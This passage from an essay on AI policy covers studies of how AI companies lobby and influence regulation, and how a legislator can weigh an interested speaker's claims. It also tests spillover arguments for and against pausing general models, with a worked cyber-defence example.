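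Campaign-finance records show who paid and which candidates they supported, but not which argument, if any, changed a legislator's mind. Lobbying disclosures do not show this either, because they list clients and subjects but not what the lobbyist said. They are still useful for measuring lobbying effort. Public Citizen, a consumer group, found that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 per cent in 2023, and that industry had hired 85 per cent of them.

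### Research on how companies influence policy

That count appears in Wei, Ezell and colleagues' study of regulatory capture, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* They define capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. Under this definition, a company that persuades a government to adopt a good policy has not captured it.

Early in 2024, Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with policy experts from governments, universities and civil society. In 15 of them, experts said that AI companies set the agenda by influencing which problems policymakers consider. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews and influence over academic research in 10. Most experts worried that regulatory capture would lead to weak rules or none. One, from a European think tank, gave the example of shifting requirements from model developers to the companies that deploy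 the models.

Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy. The sample was small and included nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. The interviewer also showed interviewees a list of possible channels of influence, which may have prompted some answers. The study is therefore better evidence of how companies try to influence policy than of how often they succeed.

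Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for such methods in news articles about large international AI events. They identified 27 patterns, many of them familiar from the tobacco, drug and oil industries, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News articles can reveal tactics that companies would not disclose themselves, but they miss meetings that no journalist heard about. A count of tactics also does not measure their effect.

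Written comments to federal agencies leave a fuller record. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments from 40 federal consultations on AI. The study used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared commenters, adjusting for comment length. For a comment of typical length, businesses cited about four sources and civil-society groups about nine. Universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the rate of businesses.

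These results count against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence in public comments, and suggest that many business claims reach officials with little support. But Tran and colleagues excluded supporting documents, so a company that attached a long technical report and cited little in its letter would look less informative than it was. They also counted citations without judging how commenters used them, and could not tell whether the comments affected any rule.

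### What a speaker's interest shows

A company's interest in a claim does not make the claim false. It does make the company's word weaker evidence, and a short calculation shows by how much. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a rule would seriously delay medical research. If a speaker would say so with probability t when it is true and f when it is false, the legislator's new estimate should be

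0.3t / (0.3t + 0.7f)

A company that would lose money under the rule might make the claim nine times in ten whether or not it is true, so t and f are both 0.9 and the estimate stays at 30 per cent. A cancer researcher with nothing at stake might make it nine times in ten if it is true and three times in ten if it is false, so the researcher's claim would raise the estimate to 56 per cent.

The estimate does not fall below 30 per cent because a company makes the argument, so a legislator who rejects the argument because it comes from lobbyists is also making a mistake. A company can also supply better evidence than its word, such as published records of how many drug researchers use its models and for what. Such records deserve attention, and the company may be their only source, but an outsider should check them.

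Companies can also gain from restrictions. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* points out that much of the cost of complying with a rule is fixed, so a large company can bear it more easily than a new competitor. A leading developer's request for regulation may therefore be more self-interested than it looks. Accusations of regulatory capture also need scrutiny because companies sometimes make them against rivals, as Wei and colleagues observe.

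### How supporters of restrictions use spillovers

People who want restrictions also appeal to the links between applications. Some argue that narrow rules will fail and only a broad pause can work. One reason is PauseAI's worry that narrow models could become general. The best evidence for this view comes from Claude Opus 5, which became much better at attacking software without deliberate cyber training. A law against deliberate cyber training would not have stopped that improvement, but a pause on general progress might have.

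But Opus 5 still lagged well behind Mythos 5 at building attacks, so the narrow measure may have achieved something. Someone who says that narrow rules fail should say whether the rules would have no effect or only delay the restricted capability. A year's delay might give defenders enough time to repair their most important systems.

Other supporters argue that a pause would sacrifice little. Ralston counts on specialised models to deliver the medical benefits, and some supporters of pausing only recursive self-improvement (RSI) expect companies to move resources into biology.

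Supporters of a pause on general models cannot easily argue both that narrow rules will fail and that a pause would sacrifice few benefits. If a general model's abilities are so closely linked that nobody can hold back just one, a pause also holds back the abilities that doctors and chemists use. General models also help to build specialised ones, which weakens the reply that medicine needs only specialised models.

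Opponents of restrictions have a similar problem. Some argue that limits on models will delay cures, which assumes that applications are closely linked. Others want to regulate only uses, which assumes that a rule on one use won't affect the others. Both can be right, because a rule on hiring software doesn't stop anyone from improving the underlying model. But someone who accepts that reasoning can't also claim that every rule on a use will discourage all innovation.

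Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of broad restrictions where they would stop, and whether they would ban models that anyone can download, require approval for every release, or limit where researchers may travel. This is a fair question for anyone who argues from spillovers, because the reasoning used to justify extending a ban from one ability to a whole model can also be used to justify extending it to chips and then to people.

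### A test for spillover claims

A legislator can put five questions to anyone who makes a spillover claim, whichever side they are on:

1. Which route does the claim depend on: lost demand, lost data and code, lost transfer inside a model, or displacement?
2. How large is the effect, and over what period?
3. Would money, staff or computing power move elsewhere and offset it?
4. Could a narrower rule reduce the same danger with less collateral cost?
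5. Does the speaker say the opposite elsewhere?

*Stop the AI Pause* claims that a pause on frontier models would delay medical advances, but does not explain how. The most plausible explanation is that medical researchers would have to wait for better general models, which would slow their coding and analysis. The delay could grow if developers lost revenue and cut research that medicine also depends on.

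Orrell, Thierer and Meserole also don't estimate the size of the effect, which depends on how long the pause lasts and how many new treatments need the delayed models. If a fifth of future drugs needed those models and arrived six months late, the average delay across all drugs would be about five weeks. If the pause lasted three years and half of drugs needed the models, the average delay would be 18 months. Drugs already in clinical trials would hardly be affected, so most of the harm would come years after the pause began and would be easy to overlook.

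Displacement could offset some of this for the first few years, if companies moved the freed money into biology. Narrower rules are also possible, such as a pause on RSI alone or a pause that lets regulators approve training runs for biology.

The three writers weaken their claim elsewhere in the same article, where they reassure readers that many of the breakthroughs will take years to be developed and adopted, so existing laws can manage them. If adoption is the slow part, a six-month pause in training matters less, which makes the claim weak for the pause they were criticising. The claim is much stronger for a pause of several years that covers every general model, though nobody has measured the delay in that case either.

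People who think use-based rules suffice take a different view of the routes. They say governments can stop harm at the point of use and leave the shared model intact. This works well for hiring or lending but badly for RSI, which happens inside the developer. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a catastrophic loss of control speculative and expect ordinary testing to expose an unreliable system before anyone trusts it with important decisions. They therefore disagree with Sanders and Casar mostly about the danger, and better evidence on spillovers would not settle that disagreement.

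For cyberattacks, the claim depends on how much defences can improve. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year and defences stop 90 per cent, so 100 succeed. If AI lets criminals make 10,000 attempts of the same quality, defences have to stop 99 per cent to keep successful attacks at 100. Large technology companies may manage that, but Kapoor and Narayanan list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended, and concede that governments have done little to help them.

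Displacement can occur whether rules target AI models or the companies using them. Restrictions on leading models can send attackers to freely downloadable ones, which Kapoor and Narayanan believe are only months behind. Rules that bind only the companies using a model may lead its developer to do less safety work, as happens in an economic model by Laufer and colleagues.

A use-based rule is already the narrow option, so the fourth question must be reversed to find the smallest addition that would fill the gap. One candidate is a short delay before the general release of a model with dangerous skills, with early access for defenders, much as Anthropic arranged for Claude Mythos Preview. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access "might be helpful in the short run" and that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. They also want transparency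 from developers and large public investment in defence. Lobbyists who cite them as a reason to place no duties on developers are therefore asking for much less regulation than the two researchers recommend.
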